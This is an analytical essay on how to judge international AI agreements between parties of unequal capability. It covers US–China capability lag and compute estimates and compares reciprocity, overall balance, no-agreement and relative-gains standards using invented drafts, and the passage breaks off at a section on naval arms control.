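# Evaluating international AI agreements between parties of unequal capability

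## The parties, the gap between them and what has to be judged

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of promises about how the parties will build, test, use or share AI systems. The parties may be states, or a state and a company that trains the systems. The United States and China, home to the most capable models, have exchanged a few such promises since 2024, most of them general, and researchers have described much stricter ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), for instance, starts from a treaty under which the NATO countries and China would keep the training of every new model below a fixed amount of computing power. Most such agreements join parties that differ widely in what they can do with AI. That makes them hard to judge, because the same promise can require one party to give up a great deal and the other nothing.

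A limit on computing power, for example, can constrain one country more than the other. Developers measure the computing power, or compute, used in a training run by counting arithmetic operations. Suppose that in 2025 the United States and China had agreed to keep each training run below 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4 that year, and that Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ to train Qwen3-Max, one of the larger Chinese models. It marks both estimates as speculative. If they are right, the limit would have prevented xAI from training Grok 4, while Alibaba could have used six times the compute of Qwen3-Max and still complied.

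Other rules that are the same for both countries burden China more. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained model's numerical parameters and anyone can run it on their own machines. The leading American companies keep their best models closed. If both countries banned open-weight releases, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in Beijing would have to change how they reach customers, but Anthropic would be barely affected.

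A rule can also look lopsided but be fair in its effect. Suppose the United States accepts fifty inspections of its large data centres a year and China accepts ten. If the United States has five times as many of these data centres, inspectors see the same share in each country.

An obligation is one thing that a party commits to do or not do, such as staying below the limit or admitting inspectors. Compliance means doing what the obligation requires, whether or not the obligation is fair or useful. Alibaba, for example, would have complied with the limit above without changing its plans.

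Item-by-item reciprocity, which scholars call specific reciprocity, requires each obligation on one party to be matched by the same or an equivalent obligation on the other. Overall balance requires the whole package to be fair or acceptable to both parties, even if individual obligations differ. A deal in which only the United States limits its training runs and only China stops publishing model weights clearly fails item-by-item reciprocity. Whether it is balanced overall depends on how much each country gives up and what it gets in return.

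The baseline for measuring gains and losses is the no-agreement alternative, meaning what each party can expect if nobody signs. This can be very different from the present situation, which people are tempted to use instead because the alternative has to be forecast. A country that gives up a year of progress loses a lot compared with its current plans, but it may still come out ahead if the alternative was a race in which its companies would have rushed out unsafe models. Relative position, meaning how far one party is ahead of or behind the other, is a separate matter. A deal could leave both countries safer than they would be without it and still narrow the United States' lead over China, which a negotiator in Washington who cares about the rivalry will count as a loss.

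### Who the parties are

The pairing that gets the most attention is between rival states that both have companies training models at or near the frontier (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date). The more capable state is the leader and the other is the follower. They differ in degree, since developers in both states train the same kind of system with broadly similar methods, and the follower reaches most capabilities some months after the leader. So each can hurt the other by cheating, and each has something similar to give up.

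A state without frontier AI differs in kind from a leading state because it cannot race. It gives up nothing today by promising not to train dangerous models, so that promise is worth little. But it may have other things the leader wants. Although the Netherlands trains no frontier models, the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Other states have cheap power, investment money or a large market.

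A government may have no capable AI model of its own and still have the power to ban, tax or inspect a developer that does. But it can learn some things about the developer's models only by asking. A July 2026 test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, shows this dependence. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a Chinese model with American ones. To measure the American models' full capabilities, CAISI used versions that are unavailable to the public and have some safeguards switched off. An example of government power over a company is that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, paused its official exports to China after Washington tightened controls on one of its chips, the H20, according to Epoch AI.

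### How far Chinese models trail American ones

An evaluation of an agreement between the United States and China starts with the size of the capability gap between them. Finke expects the signatories' incentives to be sensitive to that gap. He thinks a country with a bigger lead can insist that the limits end only when the danger has fallen, even though that is harder to verify than a fixed end date.

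The usual measure is the capability lag, which is how many months ago the leader first reached the follower's current capability. Testers give many models the same benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), take the best Chinese score and look up when an American model first reached it. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Finke's paper uses the seven-month average.

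The most careful measurements for 2026 come from CAISI, which in April put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind. In July it tested another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI's staff downloaded the weights, ran the model on their own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check their setup. They combined the results using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so that models tested on different tasks can be compared on one scale. GLM-5.2 came out level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months.

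Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 eight days after the date on that report, and the lag seemed to vanish. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the newest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, the part of a website that users see, in which people vote for the result they prefer. Kimi K3 did much worse on harder tests. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported a score of about 39 percent on the hardest expert-level tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, far behind the best American models. The British and American testing institutes placed it significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking tasks in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the general ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 fell from third in the world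 in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The model had not changed in those two months, but American developers had released new ones.

The autumn figures look even less compatible. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that in October Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark against 83.4 for Anthropic's, a gap of about 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested a lag of up to nine months. It reported that the best public American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its method a few weeks earlier, which accounts for some of the difference.

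Most of the rest arises because a percentage gap depends on how hard the test is. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91 percent for GLM-5.2 and 93 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Nearly all models get nearly every question right on that test, so their scores bunch together. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, the scores were 42 and 80 percent. Developers also cannot train on a test they have never seen. The 2.7 percent gap that Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford's AI Index in April needs the same caution as Bloomberg's. For judging an agreement, a lag in months on hard or unpublished tests is the better guide.

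Several of the estimates of the gap in months cover only part of what models do. Those in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, cover only hacking skills. Epoch AI also tracks the gap between open-weight and closed models. This is close to the gap between China and the United States but not the same, because some Chinese developers now keep their best models closed.

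| When | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to end of 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and the US frontier | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and the closed frontier, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
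| Since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| Autumn 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese models, press estimate | Up to 9 months |

The table supports an estimate of a six-to-nine-month lag in general capability at the end of 2026, though this is less certain than the single figures suggest. Epoch AI's error margin for GPT-5.2 spans about eight points on the index. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the uncertainty about one model's score equals about seven months of progress, as much as the average lag.

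Nearly everyone who publishes a figure for the gap has an interest in what it shows. Z.ai, which floated on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, described GLM-5.2 as falling between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below the older Opus 4.6 on its private programming test. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported the 3 percent figure. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which also writes the export rules on chips, and a visible Chinese lag reflects well on those rules. CAISI tests American models with safeguards off, which makes the gap wider than a paying customer would see but is the right choice for measuring what each country could do.

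### Compute and chips

Estimates of compute differ more than estimates of lag. At the low end, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), a consultancy's analysis, reports another Epoch AI estimate of roughly 15 percent for China and about 70 percent for the United States. It also cites a remark by the research organisation RAND that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold.

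China's official count, which Tao also gives, was 788 exaflops in June 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, and Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual unit for such comparisons, manages about a thousandth of that, so the official total equals roughly 800,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million from the supply side. A companion ChinaTalk piece estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need for what they do and arrived at nearly the same number. The two analysts did not compare notes until both had finished, which is some reassurance, but the demand-side analyst admits to a good deal of guesswork and allows that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The official figure is older and counts operations at a different numerical precision, so only part of the difference between it and ChinaTalk's estimates is a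 real disagreement.

Smuggled and rented chips widen the range of estimates of China's compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle value, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Rented chips are even harder to count, because Chinese companies can legally train models on chips in someone else's data centre, and cloud providers do not publish who their customers are. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. Together with the 5 percent that Chinese companies own, this would give China between about a twelfth and about half of the world's compute, though the upper figure is a ceiling and almost certainly far too high. An agreement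 that caps each country's total would have to specify which country a rented chip counts towards before anyone could check compliance.

The US Commerce Department has recently tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.ai has since delayed releases because it lacks chips, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. If the reports are right, Chinese companies were renting enough computing power for its loss to matter, and Washington can reduce how much they rent.

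The American lead is widest in chip production. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company plans which projects that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce 4 percent as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. According to another study it cites, the United States would have about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector if controls were tightened. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies in selling models and wrote the paper to argue for such controls, so both numbers support its case. The lead itself is less open to doubt, because Chinese factories lack the most advanced machines for printing chips and cannot yet make large quantities of the fast memory that AI chips need. Within China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute, partly because Nvidia's official sales there had stopped. That ranking is based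 on rated speed, which may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI noted that Nvidia was preparing to sell China its more powerful H200, and large sales of it would change the shares again.

### Why the figures do not add up to one gap

The model lag does not neatly follow the compute gap, and compute is a poor guide to the distance between any two models. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 used more than thirty times the compute of Qwen3-Max, yet it scored only about two points higher on the index, and Qwen3-Max came out two months later. Over several years, though, compute probably does determine how fast a country can advance, and Anthropic's argument for controls rests on that longer view.

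The leader's public models also understate its capability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21, the publicly available GPT-5.5 scored 41, and Mythos Preview scored 57. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed the restricted model by nearly twice as much as it trailed the public one. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 compared only publicly released models. Outsiders know even less about models that companies, including Chinese ones, have shown to nobody.

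China, the follower, is ahead in some areas. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. According to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global, it also leads in robots and produces 41 percent of the most influential AI papers, while the United States leads in notable models (50 to 30) and had $286 billion of private investment. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, disputes the argument that strengths like these will carry China past the United States. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and extra power does little for a developer who cannot get enough advanced chips. Of a hundred leading Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. China's supposed advantage in data is also smaller than it seems, because developers in both countries train mostly on the same internet, where only about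 1 percent of the content is in Chinese.

This is a convincing answer to who will build the best model, but an agreement also raises the question of who gains from its limits. If two countries freeze only their frontier models, they will compete on factories, robots and how quickly companies adopt existing models, and a country that is strong in these areas gains from the freeze. Anthropic, which is unsympathetic to the Chinese position, concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad. The gaps that matter are therefore those in what the obligation restricts and in what it leaves free. The relevant measures of the restricted activity are compute and chip supply for a limit on training runs, and the hacking scores in the table for a ban on AI-assisted attacks.

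### Lag and catch-up time

Someone weighing a pause or a slowdown also needs to distinguish capability lag from catch-up time. Capability lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability if the leader stopped. They are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as quickly as the leader did.

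Catching up may well take longer than the lag suggests. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by four months on average, and by eight points on Epoch AI's index. Eight points is about seven months of progress at the frontier's average pace since late 2024. The lag can be shorter than that because the frontier moves in jumps. Shortly after a big jump, the follower is many points behind a leader that was at its level only recently. A follower improving at the average pace would still need about seven months to reach the leader's current level, and could need longer with fewer chips.

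Catching up may also be faster, because the follower can learn from what the leader has already done. The cheapest way is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale, and several of the leading Chinese companies deny relying on it. If the accusation is right, a leader that stopped training but kept selling access to its best model would help the follower close the gap. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and if they work, catch-up time grows even in months when the lag stays the same.

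The debate in Washington mostly relies on the lag. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, and that if they slow by more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. If democracies stopped completely, the limit he describes would be the catch-up time, and nobody has published a measurement of that to compare with the seven-month lag. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a longer lead before any slowdown how long it would have to be, and none of them had a clear answer.

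## Choosing a standard: item-by-item reciprocity, overall balance and the alternatives

Evaluators who knew exactly how far ahead the United States is could still disagree about whether an agreement that narrows its lead is bad, because they may apply different standards. At least five standards are in use, and they often lead to different verdicts on the same text. An invented case with round numbers shows the differences.

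State A has 100 units of compute and state B has 15. Their negotiators have four drafts on the table:

- The cap: neither state may hold more than 30 units.
- The cut: each state gives up half of what it has.
- The freeze: each state keeps what it has and adds nothing.
- The swap: A adds nothing. B may build as much as it likes but stops publishing the weights of its best models.

The cap takes 70 units from A and none from B, which could double its holdings and still comply. The cut leaves A with 50 units and B with 7.5, so A still has 6.7 times as much as B, although the absolute gap falls from 85 units to 42.5. The freeze doesn't require either state to give up anything it has today. The swap restricts both states, but on different items.

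### What reciprocity means

Most scholarship on reciprocity between states goes back to Keohane's *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986). Keohane, an American political scientist, started from the fact that states have no government above them to enforce the rules when they cooperate. He defined reciprocity as an exchange of roughly equivalent values in which each party's action depends on what the others did before, and each returns good for good and bad for bad. *Trump, Reciprocity, and the Liberal International Order* (Peeler, 2018) separates two parts of this definition. Equivalence means that the response is about as large as the action it answers, and contingency means that the response would not have come without that action.

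In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange items of equivalent value in a set order, and each knows exactly what it owes. For example, one country lowers its tariff on a product because another has just done so, or scraps some of its missiles because the other side scrapped some. Diffuse reciprocity is looser about equivalence and order, and the partner can be a whole group. Peeler's example is the most-favoured-nation rule of the World Trade Organization (WTO), under which a country that lowers a tariff for one member lowers it for all of them. The country expects to benefit from the others' cuts in time, without tracking what each of them owes. In the abstract of his 1986 article in International Organization, Keohane acknowledges that neither kind is a perfect formula for cooperation, and adds that diffuse reciprocity depends heavily on norms of obligation.

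Overall balance combines the looser equivalence of diffuse reciprocity with the named partners of specific reciprocity. When only two states sign, nobody else can repay what one of them is owed. Scholars had mostly studied relationships in which the value and timing of concessions must both match, or in which neither matters. *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002) adds two types in which the parties care about both but accept an imbalance in one, and it traces shifts between all four types in Russian-American relations from 1947 to 1997. A deal that gave B chips this year in return for inspections three years later would be unbalanced in timing, but both states might still be content with it.

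The word "roughly" in Keohane's definition matters most when the parties are unequal. He considers patrons who sometimes give their clients more goods than they get back. The usual explanation is that the client's political deference makes up the difference, and that the patron can later turn this deference into material rewards. Ramel (2018), in *How to understand international society differently*, opens with a similar remark by the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, that reciprocity is not always equality. Keohane also notes that the exchange can favour the patron simply because he has more bargaining power, sometimes including force. So B's signature on a deal does not show that B received equal value.

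### Matching obligation by obligation

The main advantage of item-by-item reciprocity is that nobody has to put a value on the obligations. If both states accept a limit of 30 units, an evaluator can compare their obligations by reading them. The deal is also easier to defend at home, because legislators can see that the limits are equal. After the first agreement limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons (SALT I), the US Senate adopted the Jackson amendment, which asked that no future treaty leave the United States with lower levels than the Soviet Union. Matching also protects a party from trading a firm commitment for a vague one, such as a limit of 30 units for a promise to develop AI responsibly.

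The other main argument for item-by-item reciprocity is that if one party cheats, the other knows which matching obligation it may suspend. Game theorists study cheating with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. When the same players meet repeatedly, cheating becomes less attractive because the other player can respond. *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) describes the best-known test of strategies for the repeated game. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play it. The simplest of the 15 entries, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entrants, who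 could design their programs to beat tit-for-tat, but it won again.

Whether states behave this way is much less certain. Crescenzi and colleagues report mixed evidence from real conflicts and leave open why states do not use the strategy more if it works so well. Copying the other side's last move also requires knowing what that move was. Peeler points out that a state may keep complying for a time after an apparent breach to check whether the breach was real.

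Inequality causes another problem, which the tournaments leave out because all their players had the same moves. Suppose A breaks the cap and builds up to 60 units. B is now free to go above 30 as well, but it has only 15 and may need years to get there, so its right to retaliate is nearly useless. If B cheats instead, A can respond at once. Milner (1992), in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, cites the political scientist John Conybeare's argument that weaker states are less tempted to cheat because they can be surer that a stronger state will retaliate. On that argument, an identical rule restrains B better than it restrains A.

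A party may also be unwilling to retaliate in kind. Keohane gives the example of hostage-taking. Many people would think it wrong for a government to respond to the seizure of its citizens by seizing innocent people itself, so the two sides cannot reciprocate. For AI the obstacle would be partly practical. If A trains a dangerous model in breach of the rules and B responds by training one too, B adds to the danger it objected to.

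The cap, the cut and the freeze all satisfy item-by-item reciprocity because each applies the same rule to both states, and only the swap fails it. The cap passes even though it takes 70 units from one state and nothing from the other.

### What trade negotiators match

Trade negotiators dealt with unequal partners long before AI, and economists who study their bargains define reciprocity as equal changes in market access, meaning how much more each country can sell to the other, rather than as equal tariffs. Suppose two countries cut their tariffs by the same percentage and each then imports 10 percent more. If the larger country was importing goods worth $100 billion and the smaller one $10 billion, the larger has opened its market by $10 billion and the smaller by $1 billion. To reciprocate in this sense, the smaller country has to cut its tariffs further, or on more products.

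Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger gave this definition its standard formal treatment in 1999. Tariff changes are reciprocal in their sense if the value of each country's imports rises by as much as the value of its exports. Such changes leave world prices unchanged, so neither country gains by making the other's goods cheaper. Politicians often use the word differently. In the early 1980s some members of the US Congress wanted the level of openness in foreign markets to match that of the American market. In April 2025 the US government applied the word "reciprocal" to tariffs it calculated largely from the size of each country's trade surplus with the United States.

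Unlike item-by-item matching, the trade definition accounts for what a concession is worth to the party that receives it. Suppose only training runs that need more than 30 units are dangerous. B's 15 units then threaten nobody, and B could give up half of them without making A any safer. B would have to offer something else for its side of the bargain to be worth anything to A.

The parallel with trade is imperfect because countries can compare export concessions in dollars, whereas reductions in danger have no market price. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* reports the view of cooperation theorists that trade, finance, arms control and the environment may each have their own strategic structure, which affects what states can achieve together. Still, one old dispute among trade specialists applies well to AI. Arthur Dunkel, who headed the General Agreement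 on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, complained in 1984 that the search for reciprocity was slowing liberalisation. He argued that a country with high tariffs mainly burdens its own economy, but conceded that it may be worth holding back a tariff cut if this induces others to bring theirs forward. Similarly, a state that would be the first victim of its own unsafe model would be wise to stop even if nobody else did, but it has a reason to pretend otherwise until it gets something in return.

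### Adding up the whole package

Overall balance allows A and B to trade different things, which is often the source of the gains. A has compute it could limit, and B often publishes its models. If each restricts what worries the other most, both may be better off than under any identically worded rule. Payments can also count toward the balance. Milner's review covers Peter Haas's study of how the Mediterranean countries agreed to clean up their sea, which gives examples of such side payments, though Haas did not think they were the reason the cooperation worked.

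To add up a package's gains and losses, an evaluator needs to know where each state would be without it. Assume that in two years, with no agreement, A would have 200 units of compute and B would have 40. Both fear the race that would take them there. To end it, A would be willing to give up 120 of its units and B 30 of its own. Assume too that any of the four drafts would end the race equally well, and that closing its models would be as bad for B as losing 15 units. The totals, in units of each state's own compute, are as follows.

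| Draft | A holds | B holds | A gives up | B gives up | A's net result | B's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 30 | 30 | 170 | 10 | −50 | +20 |
| Cut | 50 | 7.5 | 150 | 32.5 | −30 | −2.5 |
| Freeze | 100 | 15 | 100 | 25 | +20 | +5 |
| Swap | 100 | 40 | 100 | 15 | +20 | +15 |

The freeze leaves A with half the compute it would otherwise have had, and B with less than half. The swap is as good for A as the freeze and better for B. So a negotiator who insists on item-by-item reciprocity would reject the draft that is best for the two states combined.

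The weakness of overall balance is that the net results depend on numbers nobody can observe. The value A places on ending the race, 120 units, is a guess about how frightened A is, or should be. If that figure were 190 and everything else stayed the same, A's result under the cap would change from −50 to +20, equal to B's, and the most lopsided of the four drafts would be perfectly balanced. If it were 50, even the freeze would leave A 50 units worse off. A minister who wants to sign and an opponent who doesn't can therefore each support their position with honest-looking arithmetic.

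Comparing the two states' gains also requires a rate for converting A's units into B's. Under the freeze, A gains more units than B (20 against 5), but B gains more as a share of what it has today (a third against a fifth). Milner remarks that researchers have neglected what leaders themselves perceive as balanced.

An evaluator can limit the damage by writing down the units, weights, period and forecast before seeing the draft. It also helps to report thresholds instead of a single score. A gains from the freeze if it values ending the race at more than 100 units, and from the cap if it values it at more than 170. For B, the thresholds are 25 for the freeze and 15 for the swap. People who disagree about how dangerous the race is may still agree on these thresholds, and can then see which of their beliefs would have to change to alter their view of the deal.

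Packages of unlike things are also harder to enforce. If B breaches the swap by publishing the weights of one model, the breach has no natural counterpart, so the drafters would have to specify how much compute A may add in response. The order of performance also matters. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* makes the general point that when two parties perform in turn, the first risks exploitation and has to trust the other. If B withdraws its open models in January and A is supposed to stop building in June, B will have lost customers to other developers by the time it learns whether A will comply.

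### Doing better than with no agreement

A more modest standard is that each party should be better off with the agreement than without it. Its big technical advantage over overall balance is that each state judges by its own values, so nobody has to compare A's gains with B's. The standard also bears directly on whether a deal will last. According to Milner's summary, the economist Telser showed that an agreement can hold with no outside enforcer as long as each party believes it does better by continuing than by ending it, provided that the dealings have no known last round and the parties care enough about the future.

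By this standard, the freeze and the swap pass, and the cap fails because A loses. The cut also fails, although it treats both states in the same proportion, because on these numbers both would do better to continue the race.

But the standard is only a minimum, because it passes any deal that leaves each party slightly ahead, even if one party takes nearly all of the gain. A stronger party can also manipulate the result by making the weaker party's no-agreement alternative worse. If A threatens to cut off B's supply of chips, B can expect only 20 units in two years instead of 40. B then gives up 5 units under the freeze instead of 25, and its net result rises from +5 to +25. The agreement is the same and B still ends up with 15 units, but its gain has grown because A made the alternative worse. A can also bluff about its own plans. If it announces that it will build 300 units with no intention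 of doing so, its sacrifice under the freeze seems to double.

### Keeping the lead

Many officials would say this misses the point, because in a rivalry it matters who is ahead. The classic statement of this view is Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a realist reply to Keohane and other scholars who were more hopeful about cooperation. Grieco argued that states, with no government above them, fear for their security and so try above all to stop others from gaining on them. In his view a state will turn down or leave even an arrangement that gives it large absolute gains if it believes its partners are gaining more.

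Grieco also put this into a formula. A state's satisfaction is its own gain minus k times the difference between its partner's gain and its own, where k measures how much the state minds falling behind. Lieshout (1992) found in *Neo-institutional realism* that the formula does not always match the verbal claim. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the result is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5. Because this is above zero, the state cooperates even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout's larger objection is that Grieco leaves out what happens if the state refuses. A state may hate that an ally will gain more from their alliance and still join it if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy.

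Measuring gains against the no-agreement alternative, as the table does, meets that complaint and makes the formula usable, though it treats a unit of A's compute and a unit of B's as worth the same. Under the freeze, B gains 5 and A gains 20, so B's satisfaction is 5 − 15k, and B should refuse if k is more than a third. Under the swap, B's satisfaction is 15 − 5k, and B should accept unless k is above 3. A gains more than B in both drafts, so it has no such concern about either. The follower therefore has a relative-gains objection to the freeze, although people in Washington usually discuss the leader's relative position.

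Two papers from 1991 narrowed the conditions under which worries about relative gains block agreement. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that these worries impede cooperation between two states, but matter much less if the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less again with more than two competitors. The contest between the United States and China at the AI frontier is close to a two-player one, which makes the worries more of an obstacle. But if both governments would rather stop than race, because they fear an accident more than they fear each other, it is not a prisoner's dilemma, and a somewhat larger gain for the other side should not prevent a deal. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern to the constraints that states face. The states in his model care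 only about how well off they are, yet they guard their relative position whenever a rival could later use its gains to attack successfully with little loss to itself. Lieshout adds that states with very different capabilities are less sensitive to gaps in what they gain. If they are right, the United States should worry more about a deal with China than about the same deal with the Netherlands, and only to the extent that a lead in AI can become a military one.

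An evaluator who wants to preserve relative position has to decide how to measure it. With no agreement, A's advantage over B would shrink from 6.7 to 1 today to 5 to 1 in two years, while the gap would widen from 85 units to 160. The freeze keeps both at today's figures, so after two years A's lead would be larger than with no agreement if measured as a ratio, but smaller if measured in units. The cut also preserves today's ratio but reduces the gap below 85 units. Under the cap, A's lead collapses by either measure once B has built its 30 units. A ratio of compute is also an uncertain guide to capability, as the comparison of Grok 4 with Qwen3-Max showed.

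A standard that preserves the ratio between the two states' compute can approve bad agreements and reject good ones. It would approve an agreement under which both states doubled their compute, even if the extra compute made both of them less safe. It would also have A reject the swap, which ends the race on terms A is willing to accept, because B would then have 40 units to A's 100. And it requires the follower to sign an agreement that fixes its inferiority, which a government can accept much more easily for a year or two than permanently.

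### Asking less of the weaker party

Trade and climate treaties have often excused weaker members from part of the common burden. In 1965 the members of GATT added a chapter to their agreement in which the rich countries declared that they did not expect developing countries to reciprocate their tariff cuts. When WTO members opened the Doha round of trade talks in 2001, they promised developing countries "less than full reciprocity", which negotiators later expressed through the Swiss formula. Under this formula the new tariff is *at*/(*a* + *t*), where *t* is the old tariff and *a* is a coefficient that also serves as a ceiling. A 2008 draft gave rich countries a coefficient of 8 and developing countries one of between 20 and 25. A tariff of 30 percent would have fallen to 6.3 percent in a rich country, and to 13.6 percent in a developing country with a coefficient of 25. Both groups would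 have cut their tariffs, with high tariffs falling most, but developing countries would have kept more protection.

The 1992 climate treaty is based on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The argument is that rich countries caused most of the problem and can best afford to fix it. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 they accepted binding limits on their emissions, while developing countries, including China, accepted none. The US Senate had already resolved by 95 votes to 0 that it would not approve such a treaty, and the United States never ratified the protocol. About a decade after Kyoto, China became the world's largest emitter, still without a binding limit. The protocol also used a poor baseline. It limited Russia to its 1990 emissions, from before its economy collapsed, so Russia could comply without doing anything, much as B can under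 the cap.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also favoured developing countries, but its main concession was ten extra years to meet the same obligations. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it. The comparison with Kyoto is imperfect, since industry soon found affordable substitutes and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Still, it suggests that relief with an end date is easier to sustain than a permanent exemption. Tariff preferences for developing countries raise the same difficulty in trade negotiations, and Keohane mentions the debates over when newly industrialising countries should "graduate" to full reciprocity.

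For AI, the argument for asking less of the weaker party is strongest where the danger is concentrated in the leader's systems. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever country emits it, while a small data centre in B may pose almost no risk compared with A's largest training runs. But a follower may catch up. If Chinese developers are six to nine months behind, a two-year exemption could cover the models that the agreement is meant to prevent. A state with no frontier AI could keep such an exemption for much longer without harming the others.

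### Where the verdicts part

Scored on the numbers above, the four drafts come out like this:

| Standard | Cap | Cut | Freeze | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-by-item reciprocity | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| Overall balance | Not met | Not met | Depends on the weights | Met |
| Better than no agreement | Not met: A loses | Not met: both lose | Met | Met |
| Relative position kept | Not met | Met by ratio, not by gap | Met | Not met |
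| Weaker party owes less | Met | Not met | Not met | Met |

The last row shows what each state gives up as a share of what it would have had. Under the freeze, A gives up 50 percent and B gives up 63 percent, so a rule that simply requires everyone to stop takes a larger share from the follower, which was growing faster.

No draft meets all five standards, and none could if compute is the only thing being negotiated. If B gives up a smaller share of its compute than A does, the ratio between them shifts in B's favour. A deal can be easier on the weaker party and also preserve the leader's ratio only if the relief comes in another form, such as money, access to models or a later deadline.

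It makes sense to apply the no-agreement test first, because it needs the fewest assumptions and a government that expects to lose by a deal is unlikely to sign it or stay in it. Relative position matters to the extent that a lead could be turned into force, and an evaluator who relies on it should explain how that could happen. The choice between item-by-item reciprocity and overall balance depends largely on whether the two states have the same thing to give. A duty to report accidents, or a ban on using AI to attack hospitals, means about the same in both countries, so a negotiator who insists on a matching promise loses little and gains a clear rule about what to suspend if the other side breaks its promise. Equal limits on compute have such unequal effects that evaluators should also assess the overall balance, and write down the weights before anyone knows which draft those weights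 favour.

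## How the standards worked in naval and nuclear arms control

Rival states have bargained over unequal forces for about a century, first over battleships and later over missiles and tanks. Most of their agreements have ended, so an evaluator can look up the terms, the standards that supporters and critics applied, and the outcomes.

### A fixed ratio: the Washington Naval Treaty

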